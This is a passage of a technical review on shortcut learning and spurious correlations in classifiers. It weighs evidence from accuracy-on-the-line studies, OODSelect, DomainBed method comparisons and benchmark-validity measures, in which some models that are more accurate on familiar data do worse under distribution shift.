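The ordinary classifiers built on any one network had very similar ID accuracy, but those with higher ID accuracy mostly did worse at the new hospital. The differences came mainly from the number of training passes. The varied classifiers covered a wider range of ID accuracy and made the pattern clearer. Their OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

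Teney and colleagues then kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes through the data and plotted those from the ten networks together. The points formed a vertical line, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported for Camelyon17. Differences between the networks had hidden the trade-off within each one. This is good evidence that a survey of fully trained models can miss such a trade-off. But Camelyon17 was already the clearest exception to the rising lines. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues had tested networks after every pass and found them on the rising line.

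Networks should learn a simple shortcut early, as they did on Waterbirds, so its harm should shrink as they learn more. On Camelyon17, the best OOD accuracy came before the best ID accuracy, so what the classifiers learned last seems to have hurt them at the new hospital. That fits Marty and colleagues' account, in which networks gradually pick up complex, source-specific cues, at least as well as it fits simplicity bias. The evidence is indirect, because only the last layer was changing, and longer training can also strengthen a cue that the classifier already uses.

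### How common the falling pattern was

Teney and colleagues ran further experiments on five datasets they had chosen without knowing which pattern each would show. They used ordinary training and several common variations, such as balancing the classes or blending pairs of training examples, and recorded accuracy after every pass through the data.

| Dataset | Task | OOD score | Relation between ID and OOD scores |
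|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of research papers | Choose among 172 categories | Accuracy on another time period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Worst-group accuracy | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Worst-group accuracy | Trade-off when the whole network was trained, almost none when only the last layer was |
| Yearbook portraits | Male or female | Accuracy on another time period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
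| Hospital records | Will the patient soon be readmitted? | Accuracy on another time period | Mostly rising |

They count inverse patterns on four of the five datasets, "to different extent". This is weaker evidence about natural shifts than it may seem. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the trade-off is between average and worst-group accuracy, and a model can sacrifice a small group for a better average even when conditions do not change. Researchers also planted the background cue in Waterbirds. The other three datasets test on data from another period, and only the one of research abstracts had a clear trade-off. Part of that trade-off was between training methods, some of which rebalance the categories, so it may partly reflect changes in how common each category was.

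Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to estimate how often inverse patterns occur. They conclude more firmly that researchers who select models by ID accuracy and discard the rest, as many benchmark studies do, cannot find a model that is slightly worse on familiar data but better on shifted data.

### How much a cue has to weaken

Teney and colleagues also prove that such a trade-off can arise in a linear model that predicts a number from two kinds of cue. The reliable cues determine the number up to some random variation. Each spurious cue is the number plus noise, and the amount of noise depends on the data's source.

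Suppose there is one reliable cue and one spurious cue, and that both the random variation and the noise have a variance of 1 on familiar data. A model that uses only the reliable cue has an average squared error of 1 everywhere. The best model for the familiar data uses both cues and has an error of 0.5. If the variance of the noise doubles in the new setting, its error rises to 0.75, which is still better than ignoring the spurious cue. The spurious cue does net harm only when its noise variance more than triples.

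The theorem has the same condition in general form. Adding a spurious cue always lowers ID error, but it is guaranteed to raise OOD error only if the noise changes enough. Teney and colleagues therefore expect ID and OOD performance to be positively correlated under mild shifts and negatively correlated under severe ones, but this doesn't settle how many real shifts are severe.

### Memorized labels and a planted cue

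Label quality also affects whether OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. Sanyal and colleagues showed this on a version of Colored MNIST in which they controlled how many training labels were wrong. They trained small networks to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, then tested them on correctly labeled digits with a weaker link between color and label. When few training labels were wrong, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, but when many were wrong, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

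Sanyal and colleagues repeated the test on satellite images that show 30 kinds of object, such as types of building or facility. Other researchers had made the kind of object correlate with the region of the world in the training images, so region was a spurious cue. The out-of-distribution (OOD) images were the usual test set, which lacks that correlation. Sanyal and colleagues corrupted labels with a probability of one half and fine-tuned more than 400 pretrained networks.

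| Training labels | Did the networks fit every label? | ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Half corrupted | Yes | One falls as the other rises |
| Half corrupted | No, because of early stopping, stronger regularization or narrower networks | Rise together, less closely than with clean labels |
| Clean | Yes | Rise together |

The line reversed only when the networks memorized noise and the data contained a spurious cue. With clean labels, the line rose despite the planted link to region, and further tests suggested that noise without such a link was not enough either. A falling line is therefore a poor measure of a shortcut's strength, since better labels or earlier stopping can remove the downward slope. The result also weakens the surveys. The clean-label networks followed a rising line despite the planted cue, so a rising line does not prove that the training data contained no spurious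 cue.

Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a linear classifier that has a few relevant features and many irrelevant ones. To fit a wrong label, the classifier must put weight on irrelevant features that happen to distinguish that example. Each weight is small, but their effects add up under distribution shift. Suppose that memorization has put a weight of 0.1 on each of 200 irrelevant features, and that the shift moves each feature by 0.5 toward the wrong answer. The classifier's score changes by 200 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10, which overturns any correct decision with a margin below 10. With 20 such features, the change would be only 1. In their simulations with noisy labels, a larger dataset raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, since it contained more wrong labels to memorize.

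The argument requires the shift to point partly against the classifier, whereas Miller and colleagues' model of why accuracy rises together on original and shifted data assumes a shift in a random direction. Sanyal and colleagues reply that a shift exactly at right angles to a classifier is very unlikely, and that even a slight opposing component is enough if the classifier uses many irrelevant features. But in a random direction, that component shrinks as the number of features grows, so the mathematics does not establish how often real shifts oppose the classifier enough to matter. The corruption rate of one half on the satellite images is also much higher than one would expect in a carefully labelled dataset.

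### Whether the benchmarks can reveal the harm

Another reply accepts the rising lines but denies that they are relevant. It concerns the main collections that researchers use to test robustness, which include DomainBed and WILDS. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, built from seven datasets that each have data from several sources, and found that carefully run ERM did as well as the best of the specialized methods tested. WILDS is a collection of natural shifts that includes Camelyon17, the wildlife cameras and the satellite images.

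In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) observe that on popular benchmarks, ordinary training often does best and higher in-distribution accuracy usually comes with higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line. One would expect neither result if models relied on spurious cues. The researchers attribute both to the test data, in which the spurious cues do not change in a harmful way. They derive conditions that a shift must meet to reveal reliance on spurious cues, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets them.

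An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states such a condition. The relation between the non-causal cue and the label has to reverse in the new data, or the cue has to become sufficiently noisier. Colored MNIST meets the condition by reversing the relation between color and label. Salaudeen and Koyejo tested several methods on it, and all of them did well on the two sources where color has its usual relation to the label and badly on the one where that relation is reversed. The gap between the worst source and the typical one stayed wide when they added a third source with a weaker form of the usual relation, but it nearly closed when they added a source where the relation was mostly reversed. The harm measured on this benchmark therefore depends heavily on which sources the researchers include.

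Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still had accuracy on the line, which suggests that these datasets do not meet the conditions. They list a few that do and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the relation between a cue and an outcome without researchers editing the data. During a pandemic, for example, a symptom that used to indicate one disease could become common in another.

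*OoD Bench* (2022) supports part of this diagnosis by separating two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the test data contain kinds of example that the training data lack. In a correlation shift, the link between a cue and the label changes between training and test. *OoD Bench* classifies Colored MNIST as a correlation shift, but PACS and VLCS as diversity shifts. PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS contains everyday photographs from four older collections. A network may fail on a sketch of a dog because it was trained without sketches, whether or not it relied on grass in the photographs.

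If a harmful change in a cue makes the line disappear, then a line does mean that no cue changed harmfully enough to affect the overall result, and such a dataset is a poor test of methods meant to protect against harmful cues. A dataset that is "misspecified" for that purpose can still help estimate how often spurious cues do harm. The shifts in WILDS come from real hospitals, cameras and years, and if most of them leave the useful cues useful, that is some evidence that harmful reversals are uncommon among such changes.

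Selecting benchmarks this way could make the case for harm circular. Suppose researchers collect 50 natural shifts and a cue reverses in five of them. If they discard the other 45 as misspecified, spurious cues will do harm in every remaining benchmark, even though they did harm in only a tenth of the original collection. No result could then count against the claim that spurious cues are usually harmful, because researchers would discard any dataset that didn't show harm.

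Researchers can reduce this risk by checking the condition in the data rather than inferring it from the models' scores. They can measure whether a symptom still predicts a disease after a pandemic, just as they can count how often color matches the label. A benchmark chosen this way can still show that models cope with the change, whereas one chosen because the line disappeared cannot. Even this procedure only tests how models behave when a cue fails. To learn how often cues fail, researchers would need a sample of shifts that they did not select for cue failure.

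In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen disputes the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use, and says that models need to be more robust in "some critical situations". The scope of this claim is about right, because carefully chosen benchmarks can support it even if they don't show how common those situations are.

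### A fall hidden inside a rising average

Accuracy can also fall on part of the shifted data even when the line rises. Suppose four models, ordered from least to most accurate on familiar data, are tested on 100 shifted images.

| Accuracy on | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of the images | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| The other 20 images | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
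| All 100 images | 52% | 58% | 64% | 70% |

Plotting the last row, as a survey would, gives a perfect rising line. Model D has the best average, but it is right half as often as Model A on the 20 images. In the previous section's examples of hidden harm, every model shared the losses. Here the harm grows as the models improve on average. This is the pattern the surveys were meant to detect, but the average still does not show it.

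Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect to find such images. They train between about 700 and 4,200 models on each dataset and record which shifted examples each model classifies correctly. OODSelect then looks for the subset of a chosen size on which the models' OOD accuracy has the lowest correlation with their ID accuracy. Because trying every subset would take far too long, OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty that keeps their total close to the chosen size.

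An optimizer that searches tens of thousands of images for a reversal might find one by luck, so the researchers used 60% of the models to choose the images, 20% to tune the procedure, and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation. A quirk of one model would not carry over to models that weren't used in the selection.

The study's chest X-ray models classified images as normal or abnormal. They were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth, from another institution. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, the study's threshold for a reversal. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models cannot dominate it.

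| Shifted data | Examples | Correlation on all of them | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
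| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-rays show the most striking reversal. The paper reports two different correlations for the 55,000 images, −0.60 in a graph and −0.46 in its full list of results. The reversal is much stronger on smaller subsets, with a correlation of −0.97 on 40,000 X-rays, for example, and it disappears at 60,000. The correlation reaches −0.77 on 1,000 wildlife photographs. PACS shows hardly any reversal, and the rank correlation on its subset is positive.

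The preprint of Salaudeen and colleagues describes accuracy on the line as "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of example, while the abstract in the conference proceedings says only that it "can be" one. The weaker wording fits the table better. The paper also says that its conclusions hold with rank correlations. That is true of the X-rays, but on PACS and at hospital 5 the rank correlation has the opposite sign, so the reversal there may depend on a few models.

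### How large the hidden falls are

A correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is, so a correlation of −0.46 on the X-ray subset need not mean that those patients would be much worse off with a better model. The subset makes up 77% of the images, yet accuracy on all the images together rises, so accuracy on the other 23% must rise more than three times as steeply as accuracy on the subset falls. If the best models were three percentage points worse than the weakest on the subset, for example, they would have to be more than ten points better on the rest.

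Camelyon17 illustrates another limit of correlations. The correlations on all the images, 0.99 and 0.80, seem to contradict the wide scatter that Miller and colleagues found on this dataset. The difference may come from the choice of models, since Salaudeen and colleagues included designs from AlexNet to vision transformers, some trained from scratch. A few very weak models can produce a high correlation even if the good models are widely scattered. The lower rank correlations, 0.81 and 0.48, are consistent with this.

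### What the controls rule out

Salaudeen and colleagues checked in several ways whether the reversal was an artifact of the method. Random subsets with more than a few hundred examples generally kept the rising trend of the full data. Subsets of different sizes that OODSelect had chosen separately overlapped much more than expected by chance. Selecting the images least similar in appearance to the training data, as measured by CLIP, often gave positive correlations, so unfamiliar appearance alone does not explain the reversal.

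They also made the selection with some families of networks and tested it on others, such as ResNets and vision transformers. For the X-rays, the reversal was weaker but still present. This reversal may therefore come partly from quirks that networks of the same design share and partly from something that different designs learn from the same data.

The most important control is a comparison with the images that models most often misclassified, because a hard or mislabelled image is not evidence of a shortcut. On these images the correlation was usually near zero. In the smallest subsets this is uninformative, because nearly every model gets every image wrong, leaving no variation to correlate. The control failed at hospital 5, where the rank correlation was −0.74 on the 2,500 most misclassified images and 0.26 on the 2,500 images that OODSelect chose. Difficulty or wrong labels may therefore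 account for some of the reversal on that dataset.

### Other ways to get a reversal

A better model can do worse than a weaker one on some examples without relying on any spurious cue. Suppose that 90% of online comments are harmless. A weak model that calls every comment harmless scores 90%. A better model that catches half of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones scores about 92%. But on the harmless comments alone, the weak model scores 100% and the better model 97%. A subset made up mostly of harmless comments would therefore reverse the models' ranking only because the weak model labels every comment harmless.

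Images with no abnormality make up 39% of the selected X-rays and 38% of all the X-rays, so a difference in class balance does not explain the result there. The paper does not make the same comparison for CivilComments, where the reversal is strong and a model can score well by always giving the most common answer.

Differences in labelling conventions are another possible explanation. The X-ray collections used for training follow different annotation guidelines, and the fifth collection may follow others still. A model that has learned the training conventions very precisely would disagree with the new labels more often on borderline images. That is a failure for anyone who relies on the new labels, but it has little to do with relying on a cue like grass behind a cow.

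Vision-language models, which learn from images with text, give some evidence about these explanations. They can classify images "zero-shot", without further training on the task. Zero-shot models with higher ID accuracy were also more accurate on the selected images. The weakest correlation was 0.62 on VLCS, 0.78 on PACS, 0.84 on the wildlife photographs, 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17. If the reversal came only from wrong labels, better zero-shot models should have done worse on the selected images too. The positive correlations therefore suggest that the reversal comes from what models learn from the particular training data.

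Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that vision-language models are robust to spurious cues. Neither set of images is familiar to a model that was not trained on the task, so comparing them cannot reveal a cue that works in one and fails in the other. The models may also have seen these public datasets during pretraining, which would make all the images familiar.

### What the selected images have in common

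If the reversal comes from a failing cue, the selected images should have something in common. In the wildlife photographs, the images OODSelect left out resemble the training data, such as a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight. The selected images include partly hidden animals and infrared pictures. Daylight may be the cue that fails, but partly hidden animals are also harder to see.

The X-ray collection includes medical and demographic records, so the selected images can be compared more carefully with the full set. Miscellaneous conditions of the lining around the lungs are labeled in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. The two also differ significantly in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices. With tens of thousands of images, however, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and seven percentage points is too small a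 difference to define a group of patients on whom better models fail.

Salaudeen and colleagues also had language and vision models describe what set the selected images apart. For the wildlife cameras, the descriptions included frost, motion blur and glare, which are plausible. But for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, the descriptions included "x-ray or radiographic". Salaudeen and colleagues say the approach was not consistent or robust, and they doubt that people could describe every cue that models use.

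The study does not measure whether the failing cues are simple. A complex pattern of scanner noise that only the best models can detect would produce the same reversal as a bright patch in the corner of an image. If models with higher ID accuracy are better at extracting subtle cues, such cues may even be the more likely cause. The reversals are evidence that some shifts harm better models on some images, which is relevant to the harm argument's claim that cues fail in use, but they are not evidence that a preference for simple rules caused the failures.

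### Whether a cue that helps on average is spurious

Some researchers would not call such cues spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute to Wenzel and colleagues the view that a correlation that holds in the aggregate is not spurious. On this view, a cue is legitimate if using it makes a model more accurate overall on new data, even if it causes errors on some images. Every imperfect cue misleads sometimes, so a definition that counts every cue that ever misleads as spurious would cover nearly everything except the label.

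Salaudeen and colleagues answer that aggregate results give a narrow view. They use the link between occupation and gender as an example. If society has the same bias everywhere, data from any source will contain it, and a recommendation system that relies on it will do well on every natural test set. The system will still work badly for people who do not fit the pattern. A survey would count the cue as harmless because it always works on average.

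The two sides can agree on every number in the table of four models and still disagree about Model D. For a tester who wants to know whether networks lose accuracy in a new place, the last row is the relevant one, and the cue that separates Model D from Model A is useful. But if the 20 images belong to patients with a particular disease, the second row matters more to those patients than the average does. The same conflict arose over blond men in CelebA, where choosing by average accuracy and choosing by worst-group accuracy led to different models.

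The second row is useful in practice only if the harmed group can be identified in advance. A hospital that knew its new model was worse for patients with a certain condition could send their X-rays to a radiologist. If the only way to find the harmed patients is to check which X-rays the models got wrong, the hospital learns that some patients will be harmed but not which ones. OODSelect has this limitation because it needs the correct labels and the answers of many models. It becomes useful to the hospital only if someone then finds a recorded trait that the selected patients share, and the seven-point difference in one diagnosis is a weak start.

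Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that researchers run the same selection on any new OOD benchmark and treat large reversed subsets as separate tests. Averages can hide harm, so the check is worthwhile. But the selection picks images on which a particular population of models fails in a particular way, and the vision-language models do not fail on them in that way. The resulting tests may therefore be much easier for better models, as ImageNet-A was.

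## Tests of whether remedies carry over from one benchmark to another

Remedies offer another way to test whether planted shortcuts resemble natural ones. If the two are similar, a training method that stops a network from relying on a planted digit or color should also raise its accuracy under natural shifts, and methods should rank in roughly the same order on both kinds of data.

A single result of this kind is hard to interpret. A remedy can fail on natural data because no shortcut was harmful there, or because it needs something that only planted data have, such as a label for the spurious cue. It can also help on both kinds of data for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, as a larger network often does. A pattern across many methods and datasets is more informative.

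### Eight methods on planted and natural data

DomainBed allows this comparison because two of its seven datasets, Colored MNIST and a set of rotated digits, are artificial, while the other five (PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet) contain real pictures from several sources. The sources differ in style, in who collected the pictures or, for Terra Incognita, in the location of the wildlife camera. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained networks on every source but one and tested them on the remaining one. They compared ERM with eight methods designed for new sources, tried 20 settings for each and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

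With settings chosen on held-out data from the training sources, the best method averaged 67.2% accuracy and empirical risk minimization (ERM) averaged 67.0%. On Colored MNIST, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%. One of them was invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced together with Colored MNIST. IRM looks for features that call for the same classifier in every source. Color helps on data from the training sources, so choosing settings this way favors networks that use it.

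Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used data from the test source to choose settings. Nobody deploying a model in a new place would have such data, but using it shows what the methods can do when well tuned. The table gives each method's accuracy minus that of ERM, in percentage points, calculated from their paper's results.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Average of the five natural datasets |
|---|---|---|
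| IRM | +11.7 | −2.1 |
| MMD | +4.9 | −0.3 |
| C-DANN | +3.5 | −1.0 |
| Group DRO | +2.7 | −1.4 |
| Mixup | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| MLDG | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| DANN | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| CORAL | −0.9 | +0.3 |

All four methods that beat ERM on Colored MNIST did worse than ERM on the natural datasets, and the three that did slightly better on the natural datasets did slightly worse on Colored MNIST. Most of the natural differences are too small to mean much individually. Without DomainNet, Group DRO, which gives more weight in training to whichever source has the largest errors, is 0.2 points ahead of ERM, and IRM's deficit shrinks to 1.2 points. Still, a gain of nearly 12 points on the planted cue did not carry over to natural data.

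One likely reason is that the datasets pose different problems. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven in which the source changes how the image relates to the label. In the others, a new source brings new kinds of picture, which *OoD Bench* calls a diversity shift, so a method that removes a reversed correlation has little to remove. The result therefore counts against treating Colored MNIST as a stand-in for natural shifts in general, though it doesn't prove that natural shortcuts are harmless.

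The study also found that a well-trained baseline, ERM, beat the published scores of specialized methods. ERM reached 85.7% on PACS, where the best earlier result was 84.5%, and 67.5% on Office-Home, where the best was 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, stronger data augmentation (randomly cropping and recoloring the training images) and careful tuning. All of these also improve accuracy on familiar data, so the finding fits the surveys of many models, in which models that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar data.

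By 2022, ERM no longer ranked first. In the comparison table of Addepalli and colleagues, it averaged 63.3% on the five natural datasets. MIRO, which keeps a network's features close to those of a pretrained model, scored 65.9%. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many points in training, scored 66.9%. Neither method tries to identify or remove a shortcut.

### Methods aimed at simplicity bias itself

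Addepalli and colleagues developed a penalty that targets simplicity bias, the Feature Reconstruction Regularizer, and tested it on both planted-shortcut benchmarks and natural data. They believe that networks learn complex features but store many more copies of the simple ones. They prove for a simple dataset that the classifier with the widest margin gives equally informative features the same weight. If the last layer receives nine copies of a digit feature and one photograph feature, all equally informative, the digit would then get nine tenths of the total weight.

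The regularizer counters this by training a second, small network to reconstruct all the features from the classifier's outputs. If those outputs reflected only the digit, the second network couldn't recover the photograph's feature, so the classifier has to use both. In the simple dataset, the regularizer gives the digit and the photograph equal total weight however many copies there are. Addepalli and colleagues first apply it to the last layer alone, then freeze that layer and retrain the rest of the network.

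The table compares percent accuracy with and without the penalty. For the ten-class joined images, the figure is accuracy with the digit averaged out, and for the natural datasets, it is accuracy on sources the network did not train on.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM with the penalty | SWAD | SWAD with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined digits and photographs | 51.9 | 68.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
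| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 54.1 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 45.1 | 46.5 | 46.2 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 69.4 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 89.2 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 80.0 |

The penalty, which makes a classifier use more of its features, gained 16.2 points on the planted benchmark and an average of 3.5 on natural data, so the benefit carried over but was less than a quarter of the size. When Addepalli and colleagues added the penalty to SWAD, a general-purpose technique, scores rose by only about one point on average and fell slightly on two datasets. Much of the penalty's benefit on natural data therefore overlaps with SWAD's. The penalty could help with unfamiliar pictures whether or not a simple cue had been misleading the classifier.

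Terra Incognita is the exception: the penalty raised accuracy there by 8.0 points over ERM and 3.2 over SWAD. A wildlife camera photographs the same scene every day, so a network can easily learn to associate the scene with the animals that live there, and that association fails at a new location. A remedy for simplicity bias should help most on data like this. But the experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show that the networks relied less on the scene.

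The varied classifiers that Teney and colleagues trained on Camelyon17 also target simplicity bias directly, because at least some of them have to use cues that ordinary training would ignore. But the classifiers that did best at the new hospital were not the best on familiar data, so choosing well among them requires labeled images from the new hospital. When researchers plant the shortcut themselves, they can make as many of the equivalent images as they like.

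A later paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), changes the bias itself by learning an activation function for each task. The activation function affects how simple a network's preferred functions are. For image classification, the learned functions were nearly identical to the standard ones, so the usual simplicity bias was already close to optimal. More complex functions worked better for tables of data, predicting numbers, artificial algorithmic tasks and cases of shortcut learning. This is roughly what one would expect if planted shortcuts were unrepresentative of ordinary image tasks. But a bias that is best for image classification in general could still be wrong for a particular shift. In Chang and colleagues' experiments with CLIP, the best strength of bias also varied with the task.

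### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

These comparisons each cover only a few methods. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, tested whether shortcut benchmarks agree with each other. They used the worst-group accuracies published by Yang and colleagues to calculate how closely scores on one benchmark correlated with scores on another. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, which contains photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock or water, were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining on balanced data was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

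Chance may account for part of the disagreement. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, a different one scored highest on Waterbirds. Scores on that benchmark had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across their methods, and in Yang and colleagues' study a single method's score varied almost as much from run to run. The order of methods with similar scores is therefore unreliable even within one benchmark. Chance is a less convincing explanation when a method falls from first place to second from last.

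Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a valid benchmark. ERM must do noticeably worse on some groups than on others, so that there is a gap to fix. Different methods must get different scores. The benchmark must also agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones, a property called convergent validity.

To measure resemblance, they needed a number for how much a spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of a task. They train one model with ERM and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, which discourages use of the spurious cue, and calculate

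*K* = log [ *P*(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / *P*(worst group's labels | ERM model) ]

*K* is zero if both models predict the worst group equally well and positive if reweighting helps. Bell and colleagues tested it on altered versions of Waterbirds, where it behaved as intended. It rose when they matched backgrounds to birds more often or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the background. They also built two datasets as checks. Citybirds copies Waterbirds with city and country scenes. Animals vs Plants has no usable shortcut, because its groups are photographs from Asia and Europe and a classifier could not tell the continents apart.

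The two spreads in the table are standard deviations in percentage points. A benchmark's convergent validity score is higher if its agreement with other benchmarks falls faster as the difference in *K* between them grows.

| Benchmark | *K* | Spread between groups under ERM | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
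| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-9, unedited photographs | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

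Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-9 meets none of the requirements and that MultiNLI and Animals vs Plants lack convergent validity. They stress that MultiNLI's creators never intended it as a test of spurious correlations. Their conclusion about ImageNet-9 is narrow because the version they used has no background labels. Its groups are just the nine classes, and similar accuracy across classes is no evidence of how accuracy changes when backgrounds are swapped.

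The table's convergent validity scores don't clearly favor planted shortcuts as benchmarks. Waterbirds and Citybirds score highest, but Citybirds is a near copy of Waterbirds, so each probably raises the other's score by agreeing with it at a distance of zero. Colored MNIST, which is also planted, scores lower than CelebA, CheXpert and CivilComments. The cutoffs are also a matter of judgment. MetaShift passes the test for spread between methods with a value almost the same as that of Animals vs Plants and less than a point above that of ImageNet-9.

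*K* bears more directly on whether planted shortcuts exaggerate the problem. The planted datasets range from 0.80 to 1.32. CelebA and CheXpert, whose cues nobody planted, are above that range, while MetaShift is far below it and NICO++ is lowest at −0.47. By this measure, some natural datasets have a worse problem than Waterbirds, and others have hardly any. Accuracy varies between groups almost as much in NICO++ as in Waterbirds (11.1 points against 12.7), but reweighting helps in Waterbirds and hurts in NICO++, a difference that the gaps alone would not reveal.

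However, a high *K* can come from class imbalance rather than a shortcut. Reweighting by group also corrects for rare classes, and in CelebA a good part of the difficulty comes from the rarity of blond hair. On CheXpert, the method with the best worst-group accuracy adjusts for class size. Natural datasets may therefore have a high *K* partly for reasons that a planted shortcut doesn't reproduce.

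### Choosing the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to calculate *K* for their data, find the valid benchmark with the closest *K* and use the method that does best there. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new problem. On five of them, counting one tie, the chosen method did at least as well as both the method with the best average over all benchmarks and the method with the best average over valid ones.

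The closest-benchmark rule produced small gains and larger losses. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 71.8% over the eight datasets, compared with 72.3% for using a single method everywhere. That method samples equally from every group during training and does best on average over valid benchmarks. The results also allow a comparison with the best method for each dataset, which could be found by trying them all.

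| New problem | Closest benchmark | Worst-group accuracy with the method chosen there | Best of all methods | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Citybirds (planted) | 74.0% | 75.1% | 1.1 |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST (planted) | 72.3% | 80.0% | 7.7 |
| CelebA | CheXpert (natural) | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.4 |
| NICO++ | MetaShift (natural) | 35.6% | 37.8% | 2.2 |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds (planted) | 86.7% | 87.0% | 0.3 |
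| Citybirds | Waterbirds (planted) | 88.5% | 90.5% | 2.0 |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds (planted) | 71.1% | 71.1% | 0 |

Only the choices for CheXpert and MetaShift carry a method from planted to natural data. One worked about as well as the choices made within one kind of data, and the other was the worst in the table. Two cases are too few to show whether methods carry over from planted to natural data, and MetaShift's closest benchmark was not very close, with a *K* of 0.80 against 0.18.

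The four methods with consistently high worst-group accuracy across datasets were also the simplest: Group DRO, sampling equally from every group, weighting examples by group size, and retraining the last layer on balanced data (similar to the method Yang and colleagues tested). All four correct imbalance and are not designed to change which cues the network finds simple.

In their last test, Bell and colleagues used Dollar Street, with regions of the world as the groups. Models do worse on household objects from non-Western regions, but *K* was low. They ask whether methods for spurious correlations are the right way to reduce that gap. The low *K* means that a remedy developed on Waterbirds is unlikely to fix the problem, not that there is no problem, since Bell and Sagun had earlier found that joint training widened a related gap on the same photographs.

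### When the validation data mislead

All these comparisons assume that researchers know the groups and have enough examples of each to tune a method. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested remedies without these advantages. They trained small networks from scratch on 800 images and tuned the remedies on another 200. In most of their datasets, the spurious cue matched the label in 98% of images, which left eight training images and two tuning images in each minority group.

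Their simplest dataset, Squares, shows a small square on a plain background. The square's brightness defines the class, and the background's brightness is the planted cue. They also used CelebA photographs with a watermark whose opacity correlates with smiling, CelebA photographs with gender as the cue for blond hair, and Camelyon17 images from two hospitals, in which the staining correlates with the presence of cancer. Follicles, a set of 1,507 microscope images, is the only dataset whose correlation they did not alter. The task is to judge whether an ovarian follicle is growing, and the follicle's size, which is not a valid criterion, agrees with the label about 82% of the time.

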